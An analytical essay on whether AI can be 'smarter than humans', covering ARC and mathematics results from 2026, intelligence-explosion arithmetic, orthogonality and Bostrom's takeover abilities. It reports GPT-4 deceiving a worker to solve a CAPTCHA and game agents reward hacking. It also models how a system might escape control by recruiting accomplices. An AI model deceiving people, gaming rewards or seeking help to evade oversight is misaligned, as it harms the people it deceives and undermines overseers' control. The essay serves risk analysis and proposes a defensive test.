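The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", meaning that a person could come to understand anything that anyone could explain. On this view, no machine could be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees, which will never understand physics however long they try. A machine's advantages would be limited to speed and memory, and people could use technology to increase their own.

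Even if Deutsch is right, people could be hopelessly outmatched. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any calculation that a computer can, but at one step per second, a trillion steps would take about 32,000 years. A modern chip can do them in about a second. Garfinkel and colleagues used people climbing on one another's shoulders to parody the argument that machines can't outmatch people because people can, in principle, do the same calculations.

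People may also understand a superintelligence's actions too late for it to help, as when a player understands a winning move only after losing the game. The AI researcher David Manheim, in *Davidmanheim's Shortform* (Davidmanheim, 2025), suggests that whether we could follow a superintelligence depends on the domain. Chess players can watch the games of AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human, and mostly see what it is doing. Manheim is less sure about a famous move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. Go experts may be unable to understand it, or it may just belong to a style they can learn.

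| Who | What may have a ceiling near the human level | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet | How much a learner gets out of a given amount of experience | A machine that learns new things from less experience than people need |
| Kelly | How good a mind can be at anything that deserves the name of reasoning | A machine that reasons much better than people in some field |
| Deutsch | What anyone could ever understand | An explanation that people cannot follow even with time and tools |

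### Results on Chollet's own tests

Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure how well people and machines cope with something new. In the first two versions, the player sees a few examples of coloured grids changed by a rule and has to apply that rule to another grid. The third, introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning.

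In a reply to Chollet, Towell put the human score on ARC at about 85% and the scores of AI systems well below that. ARC Prize's *Results* page now lists much higher scores for AI systems.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
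| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

OpenAI's best score on the games went from 8% to nearly 100% in eight weeks. Some smaller models still fail at almost all of them despite doing well on the grids.

The number of actions matters more than the score for Chollet's claim, because it shows how much a player had to try out before understanding a game. The ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public. For each level, it took the median number of actions among those who completed it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation had expected people to keep their lead on this measure.

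Ordinary players therefore used far more actions than these games require. This does not refute Chollet's claim about learning efficiency, because his formula also counts what a player knew beforehand. Astra had learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and possibly from practice on similar games. The best human players may also do better than the median. So we know a machine can work out a new game in fewer moves than most people, but we don't know whether it could do so with as little total experience as a person has had.

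The same tests undermine Chollet's other point, that memory is a side issue. Under the foundation's standard conditions, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and it scored 62.7%. The same model at the same setting scored 98.6% when the testers let it keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Whether or not better memory counts as more intelligence, it took Astra from failing many of the games to solving nearly all of them.

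ARC Prize does not consider Astra an artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most problems outside a test lack.

### Mathematics in 2026

Research mathematics is a better test of Kelly's suggestion because almost everyone would agree that it requires reasoning. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), the AI risk researcher Damon Binder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. People and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the previous six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four. According to a passage quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), 95 of the top 300 problems were resolved in 2026, seven of them by people working without AI.

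The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November with the company's internal models. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* news page, a version of the proof followed in early December in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

These results are strong evidence against a ceiling on reasoning at the level people have reached so far. They are much weaker evidence about how high the ceiling is. A powerful new tool may quickly solve a backlog of problems that happen to suit it and then slow down. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 372 results on 6 October. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it failed on more than 90% of them. We cannot tell from this whether the rest need a slightly better model or a much better one.

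Speed alone does not seem to explain these results. A fast machine can search millions of cases for a counterexample that disproves a conjecture, without any deep idea. But only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, and Binder found that counterexamples were slightly less common among AI results than among human ones. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues say rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before.

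It is harder to say whether the machines reasoned better or just reasoned more. The mathematician Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), calls two of the solutions "deeply creative". Both used Sauer's own trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another, on problems that "could not be farther apart". A person who knew every trick in every paper and never got tired might have found the same solutions. People would disagree about whether to call such a person a quality superintelligence or just a very well-read mathematician.

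So far, the mathematics is consistent with Deutsch's claim. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could use the new ideas once they understood them. But he treats this as still to come, and mathematicians cannot study hundreds of papers as quickly as a company can release them. If the backlog keeps growing, people could understand a shrinking share of mathematics even if they were still able to understand any given proof.

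### Self-improvement without a single scale

Good's argument that machine intelligence could increase itself seems to need the single-scale view, because it involves machines that are more and more intelligent. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers rebuilt the argument without that assumption. His version goes roughly as follows.

1. There is some capacity G that amplifies itself. A system with more of G than we have can create a system with more G again, and each increase leads to at least a proportionate one in the next system.
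2. G correlates, at least loosely, with some other ability H that we care about.
3. Therefore, unless something prevents it, both G and H will rise far above our level.

G, the capacity that amplifies itself, might be skill at designing AI systems, and H, the ability that comes with it, might be skill at biology or persuasion. The argument doesn't require combining them into a single quantity called intelligence, so the view that intelligence has many dimensions is no objection to it. A critic has to deny either that any capacity amplifies itself in this way or that such a capacity brings the worrying abilities with it. Correlations among AI benchmarks support the second premise for written problems with checkable answers, but not yet for persuasion or running a company.

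A commenter on *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq* similarly thinks that if intelligence is a bundle of capacities, arguments for an explosion become only "slightly weaker". How much weaker depends on whether AI research needs every capacity in the bundle. Suppose a project takes ten months, six for programming and analysis and four for waiting while experiments run. If AI does the programming and analysis ten times as fast, the project finishes in 4.6 months, a little over twice as fast as before. Even if that work took no time, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast. An explosion would require AI to shorten the waiting as well, for example by finding experiments that need less computing power.

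### When gains fade and when they grow

Chalmers saw that gains might get smaller. In his example, a 10% improvement leads to a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to only about 21%, however many generations follow.

The arithmetic is easier if we assume for now that ability has a unit and add gains in points. Suppose the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is 0.8 times the one before. The gains are 10, 8, 6.4, 5.12 and so on, and their total approaches 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50 points. If each gain is larger than the last, the total has no limit.

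| Each gain as a multiple of the last | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45 | 49 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 128 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | None |
| 1.2 | 260 | 1,867 | None |

So a system that improves itself does not necessarily explode. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes this point about AI research, where a feedback loop might speed up progress for a while and then peter out. But such a loop can still produce large gains first. Suppose a system starts at human level, set at 100 points, and its first improvement adds 10 points. It levels off at 150 if each later improvement is 0.8 times the size of the one before, and at 300 if the multiple is 0.95. The multiple can also start above 1 and fall as the easy improvements run out or as the machines approach a ceiling.

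### Do minds improve themselves at all?

Chollet's essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) argued that civilisation as a whole improves itself, but that no single brain does so in isolation and no single AI would either. In his view, a person's intelligence depends not only on a brain but also on a body, an upbringing and a civilisation full of books and tools. His evidence includes feral children, who grow up without human company and never learn to speak properly unless someone rescues them young. Science has been improving itself for centuries, and he thought its progress had been roughly steady despite enormous growth in the number of scientists.

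Mind Matters (2018) agrees with Chollet about superintelligence but points out a gap in this argument. If people need a culture to become intelligent, it is unclear how anyone produced the first one. Presumably brains and culture developed together in small steps, so dependence on culture does not rule out improvement. Current AI models learn from a large part of what civilisation has written down, so they are not much like feral children.

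In his New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang objects that many people have an IQ of 130 and some have 160, but none of them knows how to raise another person's from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than building something smarter than oneself. This shows how little anyone understands about improving brains. But engineers can inspect a program, copy it, change one part and test the result within hours, and they already know how to make AI models better.

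Chiang's other example is a compiler, a program that turns written code into instructions for a machine. A good compiler can translate its own code to produce a faster version of itself. This works only once, because the faster compiler still translates everything in the same way. In the table's terms, the first gain is 10 and the next is zero. An AI system would also stop improving after the first gain if it kept applying a fixed method to itself. To keep improving, it has to discover new methods, and the mathematics of 2026 makes it much harder to believe that machines cannot do this.

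Like Chollet, Chiang thought that groups of people with better and better tools can improve themselves. Both argue persuasively against the idea of one program rewriting itself alone until it rules the world. They are less persuasive about an AI company, which has thousands of people, far more copies of its models, and money to buy chips. If the models do more and more of the company's research, the company is a group improving itself with better tools.

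### Do new ideas get harder to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The argument for an explosion depends on improvement staying fast for a long time, and Thorstad thinks experience suggests it won't. Researchers find the easy ideas first. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Whatever improves most slowly also tends to hold back overall progress, and physics limits how small and fast chips can get. Large increases in computing power often produce only modest gains in performance. In chess, for example, each doubling of a program's speed adds a roughly constant number of rating points.

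Kelly's essay includes a similar point from Ray Kurzweil, even though Kurzweil is famous for believing in exponential progress. When Kelly asked him for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability requires exponentially more computation and complexity, so the levels themselves arrive one at a time.

Thorstad's evidence rules out an explosion only if research effort grows too slowly to make up for the rising difficulty. Suppose AI does all the research, each doubling of an AI system's capability takes twice as much research as the one before, and the first doubling takes 12 months.

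- If doubling capability multiplies the research that AI gets done by 1.5, the next doubling takes 16 months, and progress slows down.
- If it multiplies the research by 2, the next doubling also takes 12 months, and growth is exponential.
- If it multiplies the research by 3, the next doubling takes 8 months and the one after that just over 5.

In the past, better chips did not design their successors by themselves, so companies had to hire more researchers. We can therefore learn from the history of chips how fast research gets harder, but not how much research a better AI could do.

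In the last of the three cases, the doubling times of 12, 8, 5.3 and so on add up to 36 months, so infinitely many doublings would happen within three years, which is absurd. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines this kind of growth and finds that it is harder to get than recent economic models suggest. Such growth requires the time per generation to shrink rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new model always takes at least a month, for example, then capability cannot become infinite by any date.

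Growth could still be faster than exponential but finite at every date. Suppose each generation doubles capability, and the first takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4, the fourth 3 and so on. Ten generations would be complete within three years and 82 within five, so capability would be about 1,000 times its starting level after three years and about five trillion trillion times after five. No real process could continue like that, but the example shows that ruling out infinite growth is not much reassurance.

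### AI's share in AI research

Evidence about the actual feedback loop is recent and mixed. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), Naam estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. If a multiple of 1 is just enough, this suggests that the current multiple is roughly 0.1 to 0.2, so an initial gain of 10 would eventually grow to between 11 and 12.5. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data might change the answer.

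Some of that data came in November, when METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. According to Mowshowitz, METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI and saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop it from going further. This counts against Naam's view that there was no sign of acceleration. But much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from the published version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remain very uncertain about it.

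Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

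A single doubling of research speed doesn't show whether later increases will grow or shrink. If the speed goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, each increase is twice the last and there is no limit. If it goes from 1 to 2 to 2.5 to 2.75, each increase is half the last and the speed never exceeds 3. METR's figure of about 2 fits both equally well.

Claims about self-improvement depend heavily on what research needs besides thinking. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability, which suggests that AI researchers working on algorithms could have a large effect. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and adding a thousand AI researchers does not add computing power. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points to data as another possible shortage.

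Anthropic has proposed that companies publish how much of their AI research AI performs. That would be useful, but it would not directly measure the strength of the loop, because AI could write nearly all of a company's code while the pace of research still depended on how long experiments take. Figures for how much AI speeds up the research would be more informative. If companies measured this the same way every few months, readers could see whether each increase was larger or smaller than the last.

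AI could become superintelligent even if its ability to improve itself is weak. Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion but expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects. Chess programs surpassed the world champion after people had spent decades improving them without any help from the programs.

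## Stating the risk argument without a single scale

Chess programs have been far better than any human player for about 20 years, but they have no power over anyone. Height is similar, since being tall helps a person reach high shelves but brings few other benefits. People who fear superintelligence think general intelligence is different because it brings power. Bostrom points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and thinks our fate could depend on a superintelligence in the same way.

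A common short version of this argument has three lines.

1. AI will be smarter than us.
2. The smarter control the less smart.
3. Therefore AI will control us.

This is valid only if "smarter" means the same thing in both premises. There are at least three things it might mean.

| Meaning of "smarter" | Will AI be smarter than us? | Do the smarter control the less smart? |
|---|---|---|
| Better at mathematics, programming and other tests | Yes, and on many tests it already is. | Not in general. The best mathematicians do not rule their countries. |
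| Ahead in the way that people are ahead of gorillas | Unclear, because our lead also depends on culture, tools and numbers. | Yes, in the case of gorillas. |
| Better at getting its way when others resist | Unclear, because hardly any test measures this. | Yes, almost by definition. |

No row has a clear yes in both columns. The argument sounds convincing when someone supports the first premise with test scores and the second with the example of gorillas or the idea of outwitting an opponent.

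The word "us" can also change meaning, from any one person to humanity as a whole. A machine might plan better than any individual and still lose to eight billion people who have governments, armies and AI systems of their own.

### General and instrumental intelligence

A machine taking control would be a catastrophe only if it used that control badly, so a fuller argument needs a premise about the machine's goals. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct that argument as follows.

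1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is about general intelligence, like ours but greater. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a goal, whatever it is.

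Suppose both premises refer to general intelligence. A machine that far exceeded people in virtually every domain would presumably also exceed them at thinking about ethics. People sometimes give up a goal after thinking about it, so it is no longer obvious that such a machine could keep its goal, whatever that goal was.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the problem is with the first. Go programs already have superhuman instrumental intelligence, but they threaten nobody because they take only the board into account. A dangerous one would have to look beyond the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a Go program that could widen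 its view as the general does wouldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) counts Müller and Cannon's paper among the few rigorous scholarly attempts to oppose the case for existential risk. The mathematical statistician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agreed that a superintelligence could think about its goals, but expected it to judge any change by the goals it already had. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it led to more paperclips. It almost never would, so the machine would keep its goal.

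Häggström described one exception. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the machine and all its paperclips unless the machine changed its goal, and offer it 10^17 paperclips if it agreed. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström also admitted that the argument fails if three contested claims in ethics are all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. Even then, we would be safe only if those truths did not make our extinction morally preferable. He was sceptical that all three claims are true, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years at very roughly 10%.

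The philosopher Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), doubts that even these claims would help. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motive to avoid it. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, these philosophers would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but their view would not have prevented the deaths. Some people may write excellent papers on ethics without caring about ethics, and a machine could do the same.

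Dung also has some evidence from how developers train AI. Reinforcement learning can make a system very good at increasing whatever reward its developers specify, even if the reward is silly. Some programs that play video games have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned more points than playing properly.

Häggström and Dung answer the charge that the argument is invalid by arguing that a machine can understand a moral reason, in the same sense in which it understands everything else, and not act on it. But their reply works best for a machine with one fixed final goal, and it isn't clear that today's language models have one. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks regardless of what it is rewarded for.

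A goal can also be possible without being likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses writers on AI risk of defending the modest claim that a superintelligence could have bad goals and then relying on the much stronger claim that it probably would. Showing that it probably would requires evidence about how developers choose and check their systems' goals, which can't be derived from the meaning of "intelligence".

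Müller and Cannon think that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage, perhaps even on a catastrophic scale, if people design or use it badly. Their concern does not depend on a machine being smarter than us in general.

### Replacing "smarter" with a list of abilities

Häggström says in a footnote that if intelligence has many dimensions, increasing a machine's intelligence means making it better in at least one dimension and worse in none. This is dominance, applied to one machine before and after a change. The risk argument doesn't need even this definition, because it can be made without comparing intelligence at all.

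1. There is some set of abilities that would let a system take control from the people and institutions opposing it, if it were far enough ahead of them on everything in the set.
2. Developers may well build a system that is that far ahead on everything in the set.
3. Such a system may have goals that lead it to take control and do great harm.
4. Therefore there is a serious risk of catastrophe.

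In his 2014 book, Bostrom lists candidates for the set and calls them cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises what each one is for. The table's last column gives examples of how one ability could help to obtain others.

| Ability | Use in taking control | What else it could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Improving AI | Making the system itself more capable | Possibly all the others |
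| Strategy | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Better use of whatever the system already has |
| Persuasion | Escaping human control and winning support | People who do what the system can't |
| Hacking | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure | Computing power for AI research |
| Technology research | Developing weapons and surveillance | Inventions to sell |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the takeover | Hired experts |

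The list does not include poetry, humour or reading neon signs. Suppose, for illustration, that strategy, persuasion and hacking would be enough. A machine far ahead of its opponents at those three could take over even if it were worse than a child at most visual puzzles. Another machine could beat people at 95 abilities out of 100 and pose no such threat, because the five it lacked included persuasion and hacking. We therefore learn little about the danger by counting the abilities at which machines lead.

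Human history has milder examples. Dictators have seized countries by being good at strategy and persuasion, and many were not good at much else. They often had far cleverer scientists and engineers working for them.

More than one set of abilities might be enough. Skill at improving AI might be enough alone if it produced the other abilities, and it would then be the self-amplifying capacity in Chalmers's argument. A reader of *Superintelligence 8* suggested that very strong persuasion could have the same effect by getting human AI researchers to help, and that plenty of money combined with ordinary social skills might also be enough.

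To rule out a takeover by pointing to something machines can't do, a critic would need to show that every set of abilities sufficient for a takeover includes one that machines will lack. People who worry about a takeover need to find only one set that machines could plausibly master, but they have to show that it would be sufficient. Nobody has observed a machine taking over a civilisation, so Bostrom's list comes from thinking through scenarios.

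In Bostrom's chapter, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, which makes a superpower harder to show than it may seem. A program that finds more software flaws than any human expert would not meet this standard if banks and governments used equally good programs to fix those flaws first.

Bostrom also argues that strength in only a few narrow areas might be enough to colonise much of the universe eventually. But he assumes a patient, internally united power with no opponents, so his argument doesn't show how capable a machine must be to defeat opponents.

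### Savant systems

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks we could miss something important by focusing on AI that matches and then exceeds people in everything. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, defines a savant system as an AI with extreme abilities compared with people but also significant deficits. She counts today's chatbots among these systems. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but also make up facts, repeat biases in their training data and tend to agree with whatever the user already believes.

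Schneider doubts that AI will ever pass through a stage where it is at the level of a normal human across the board, which many people expect to come before superintelligence. A chatbot that overcame all its weaknesses would still be far better than people at recalling text, and no company would make it worse at this just to match a definition. A much more powerful and less humanlike machine could therefore arrive while people are still waiting for a humanlike one as a warning.

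Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree. They think hyperintelligence, Schneider's term for savant systems and superintelligence together, is much more likely than a machine that outperforms us at virtually every intellectual task. They add that the term "savant systems" borrows a label for people that many autistic people object to because it has encouraged stereotypes about them.

Whether a savant system is dangerous depends on which of its abilities are strong and which are weak. Chess programs have extremely uneven abilities and are harmless. A system that was superhuman at hacking and hopeless at spatial puzzles would be worrying, while one with the opposite profile would not. Some weaknesses may even add to the danger. For example, a system that tells people what they already believe is a worse adviser, but it could be more persuasive.

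Schneider also worries that AI services from different companies might come to work together as a larger system that nobody designed and that current safety methods do not cover. One service might be strong at hacking and another at persuasion, both abilities on Bostrom's list, so a network could have a sufficient set of abilities even if no single machine did. Schneider acknowledges that such a network would be hard to recognise because its abilities might be hidden. For the same reason, testing each service separately would not rule it out.

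### Is power the real issue?

Restating the argument answers the complaint that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, but it doesn't show that the listed abilities lead to power. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that they necessarily do in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly but slowly, and reject the idea that AI is like a separate species.

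Narayanan and Kapoor blame "the slippery concepts of 'intelligence' and 'superintelligence'" for confusing the debate, and replace intelligence with capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Capability is what a system can do. Power is how far it can change the world around it, which depends on what it has access to. A bank's software may be capable of transferring every customer's money, but it has little power if each large transfer needs a signature. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most of the control over advanced AI, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

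Two readers of *Superintelligence 8* argued over a similar point years earlier. One imagined a program so good at trading shares that it acquired a large part of the world's wealth. The other replied that the world would close its stock markets before letting that happen, and that buyers would have to turn up in person and sign on paper. If so, even enormous skill at trading would bring limited power, because the program can get rich only while people recognise its trades.

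This is a good objection to the claim that ability automatically brings power. It is less convincing against the abilities on Bostrom's list, since several of them are ways of getting access without permission. The bank's signature rule stops a program that only makes transfers, but it may not stop one that can forge the signature or persuade the manager to sign.

People may also give AI power because it is useful. A company that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower than a competitor that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that unchecked systems can make expensive mistakes, and that governments can require checks. Whether people keep control therefore depends a good deal on business and law, as well as on what the machines can do.

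A dictator or a criminal gang with full control over a very capable system could also cause a catastrophe, even if the system had no power of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such misuse as a separate risk, which seems right because preventing it requires different measures.

*AI is not normal technology* (2026) also objects that AI need not resemble past technologies even if its effects arrive gradually, because a slow start can lead to a strange result. Still, slow spread gives people time to notice problems and respond, which matters for catastrophic risk whether or not we call the technology normal.

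In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) has since maintained that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through AI improving itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The title of The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (October 2026) summarizes his general view. His disagreement with those who expect a takeover is narrower than it looks, because many of them expect such a discontinuity.

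### Does progress need more than thinking?

Kelly's fifth claim on The Technium is that intelligence is only one factor in progress. He calls the opposite belief "thinkism". Nobody can discover how cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a scientist's intelligence doesn't make a cell's metabolism run faster. If physicists became 1,000 times smarter but had no particle collider, Kelly writes, they would "know nothing new".

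He does not think simulations solve this. A simulation runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and someone has to check against reality that what it left out didn't matter. He applies the same reasoning to AI research, where new kinds of minds would need data and trial and error as well as thought.

Kelly is right that a superintelligence could not cure every disease immediately, because it would still need to run experiments. How long it would take depends on how many experiments it needs and whether they can run at the same time. Suppose a cure requires 100 experiments of one month each. If none depends on the results of another, 100 laboratories could finish them in a month. If each depends on the one before, they take more than eight years, however fast anyone thinks. But a better scientist might see that 80 of them are unnecessary, and then even a strict sequence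 would take only 20 months.

His remark about physicists also goes too far. Einstein worked out special relativity in 1905 largely by thinking about theories and results that other physicists already had. Simulations can also leave out a great deal and still be useful, as when astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead without modelling every rock on the Moon.

The abilities on Bostrom's list need experiments to very different degrees, and this matters more for the risk argument. Inventing a new weapon may take years of laboratory work, while a hacker can often test an attack on a copy of the target's software in seconds. Persuasion needs practice on people, but a chatbot with millions of users gets plenty of it. So Kelly's claim is a strong reason to doubt an instant technological revolution, but a weaker reason to doubt that a machine could steal money or win allies. Kelly expects AI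 to speed up discovery significantly, and regards a superhuman AI as a remote but possible threat.

### Acquiring what is missing

People who expect a takeover have a general reply to both objections. A system that is good enough at solving problems can treat a missing ability as one more problem to solve. If it lacks a laboratory, it can earn money and hire one. If it can't persuade people, it might design a system that can.

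Bostrom describes something similar with the terms direct and indirect reach. According to *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, speed, collective and quality superintelligences are good at different tasks, so they differ in direct reach. But each could eventually create the others, so their indirect reach is the same. For example, a fast mind that was no better than a person at hard problems could spend thousands of years of thinking time building a better mind.

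Indirect reach is plausible for people. We can't fly or see bacteria, but we have built aeroplanes and microscopes. That took us a very long time, however, and nobody was trying to stop us. A machine with opponents might have to learn persuasion or acquire money before they notice. It must also recognise what it lacks. Someone with bad judgement often thinks their judgement is fine, and so never looks for advice.

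### A plan with one weak step

A calculation shows how much depends on this reply. Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and success at one step doesn't affect the chances at another. The plan's chance of success is then the product of the ten steps' chances.

| System | Calculation | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly good at everything | 0.9^10 | 35% |
| Excellent at nine steps, poor at one | 0.99^9 × 0.3 | 27% |
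| The same uneven system, with good outside help for the weak step | 0.99^9 × 0.9 | 82% |

The uneven system has the higher average per step, 0.921 against 0.9, but without help it does worse overall because its one weak step outweighs its lead on the other nine. With help, it does more than twice as well as the even system. The help need not be very good, because the uneven system overtakes the even one once its chance of success on the weak step exceeds 38%.

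Some weaknesses matter less because the system can try again. Three independent attempts with a 30% chance each give a 1 − 0.7^3 = 66% chance that at least one works, which raises the whole plan's chance of success to 60%. Repeated attempts are realistic for guessing the password on a stolen file, but not for deceiving a security team, which will be on its guard after the first failure.

Asking for help can also be risky. If there is a 25% chance that the helper reports the system to the authorities, ending the plan, the chance of success falls from 82% to 62%. Asking would still be better than attempting the weak step alone unless the helper reported the system more than two-thirds of the time. So a system with one serious weakness would have a strong reason to look for accomplices, which would give people who want to stop it a strong reason to watch for such requests.

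### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 suggests

The uneven rows describe current AI better than the even one does. The best models can prove famous conjectures and still miscount objects in a picture. But the figure of 0.99 for the strong steps may be too high. In February 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and others published a paper on what the newsletter AI as Normal Technology calls the "capability-reliability gap" in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. They argue that developers should measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind, according to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2026). This matters a great deal in long plans, because ten steps at 0.99 all succeed 90% of the time, while ten steps at 0.9 all succeed only 35% of the time.

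There is also good evidence that help can repair a weak step. GPT-5 did almost perfectly on the search for tokens once researchers described the pictures in words, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the ARC games once testers let it keep its hidden reasoning. In both cases, one specific weakness had held back a system that could do the rest of the task.

But people supplied the help in both cases. Schneider mentions an older example in which the system found help itself. GPT-4 could not solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, so it hired a person to solve it and claimed to be visually impaired. This shows that a system can get round a weakness by deceiving someone. The request was small, however, and the person had no reason to suspect that anything important depended on it.

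Weak judgement, like that of the models whose test designs METR's staff found useless, is harder to fix. A model that can't tell a useful test from a useless one will not detect when it needs help, and may not be able to choose a good adviser if it looks for one.

Some systems, however, now need less help than they did. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting to expect rapid change. His *Import AI 477* (2026) describes AI as beginning to work at the frontier of science, "sometimes autonomously", and acknowledges that he is a leading participant in what he reports. The 2026 results in mathematics support this description, at least for that field. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check each proof and show which step failed, and no such checker exists for persuasion or strategy.

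The 82% case is therefore more realistic for work that people want done, because users will supply the missing picture description, laboratory or signature. There is much less evidence that a system could get reliable help with a plan that people would oppose, and the 27% case is more realistic for a system acting alone. The probabilities in the example are invented, so neither figure estimates the chance of a takeover.

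Even a real weakness may not last, as OpenAI's rapid progress on the ARC games showed, so nobody should rely for long on a step that machines are bad at today. A more useful test would be to give a system a long task with one step it can't do and check whether it notices the problem and finds help. Researchers could then repeat the test with a team of people trying to detect and block the system's requests for help. The difference between the two success rates would show how much protection the team provides.
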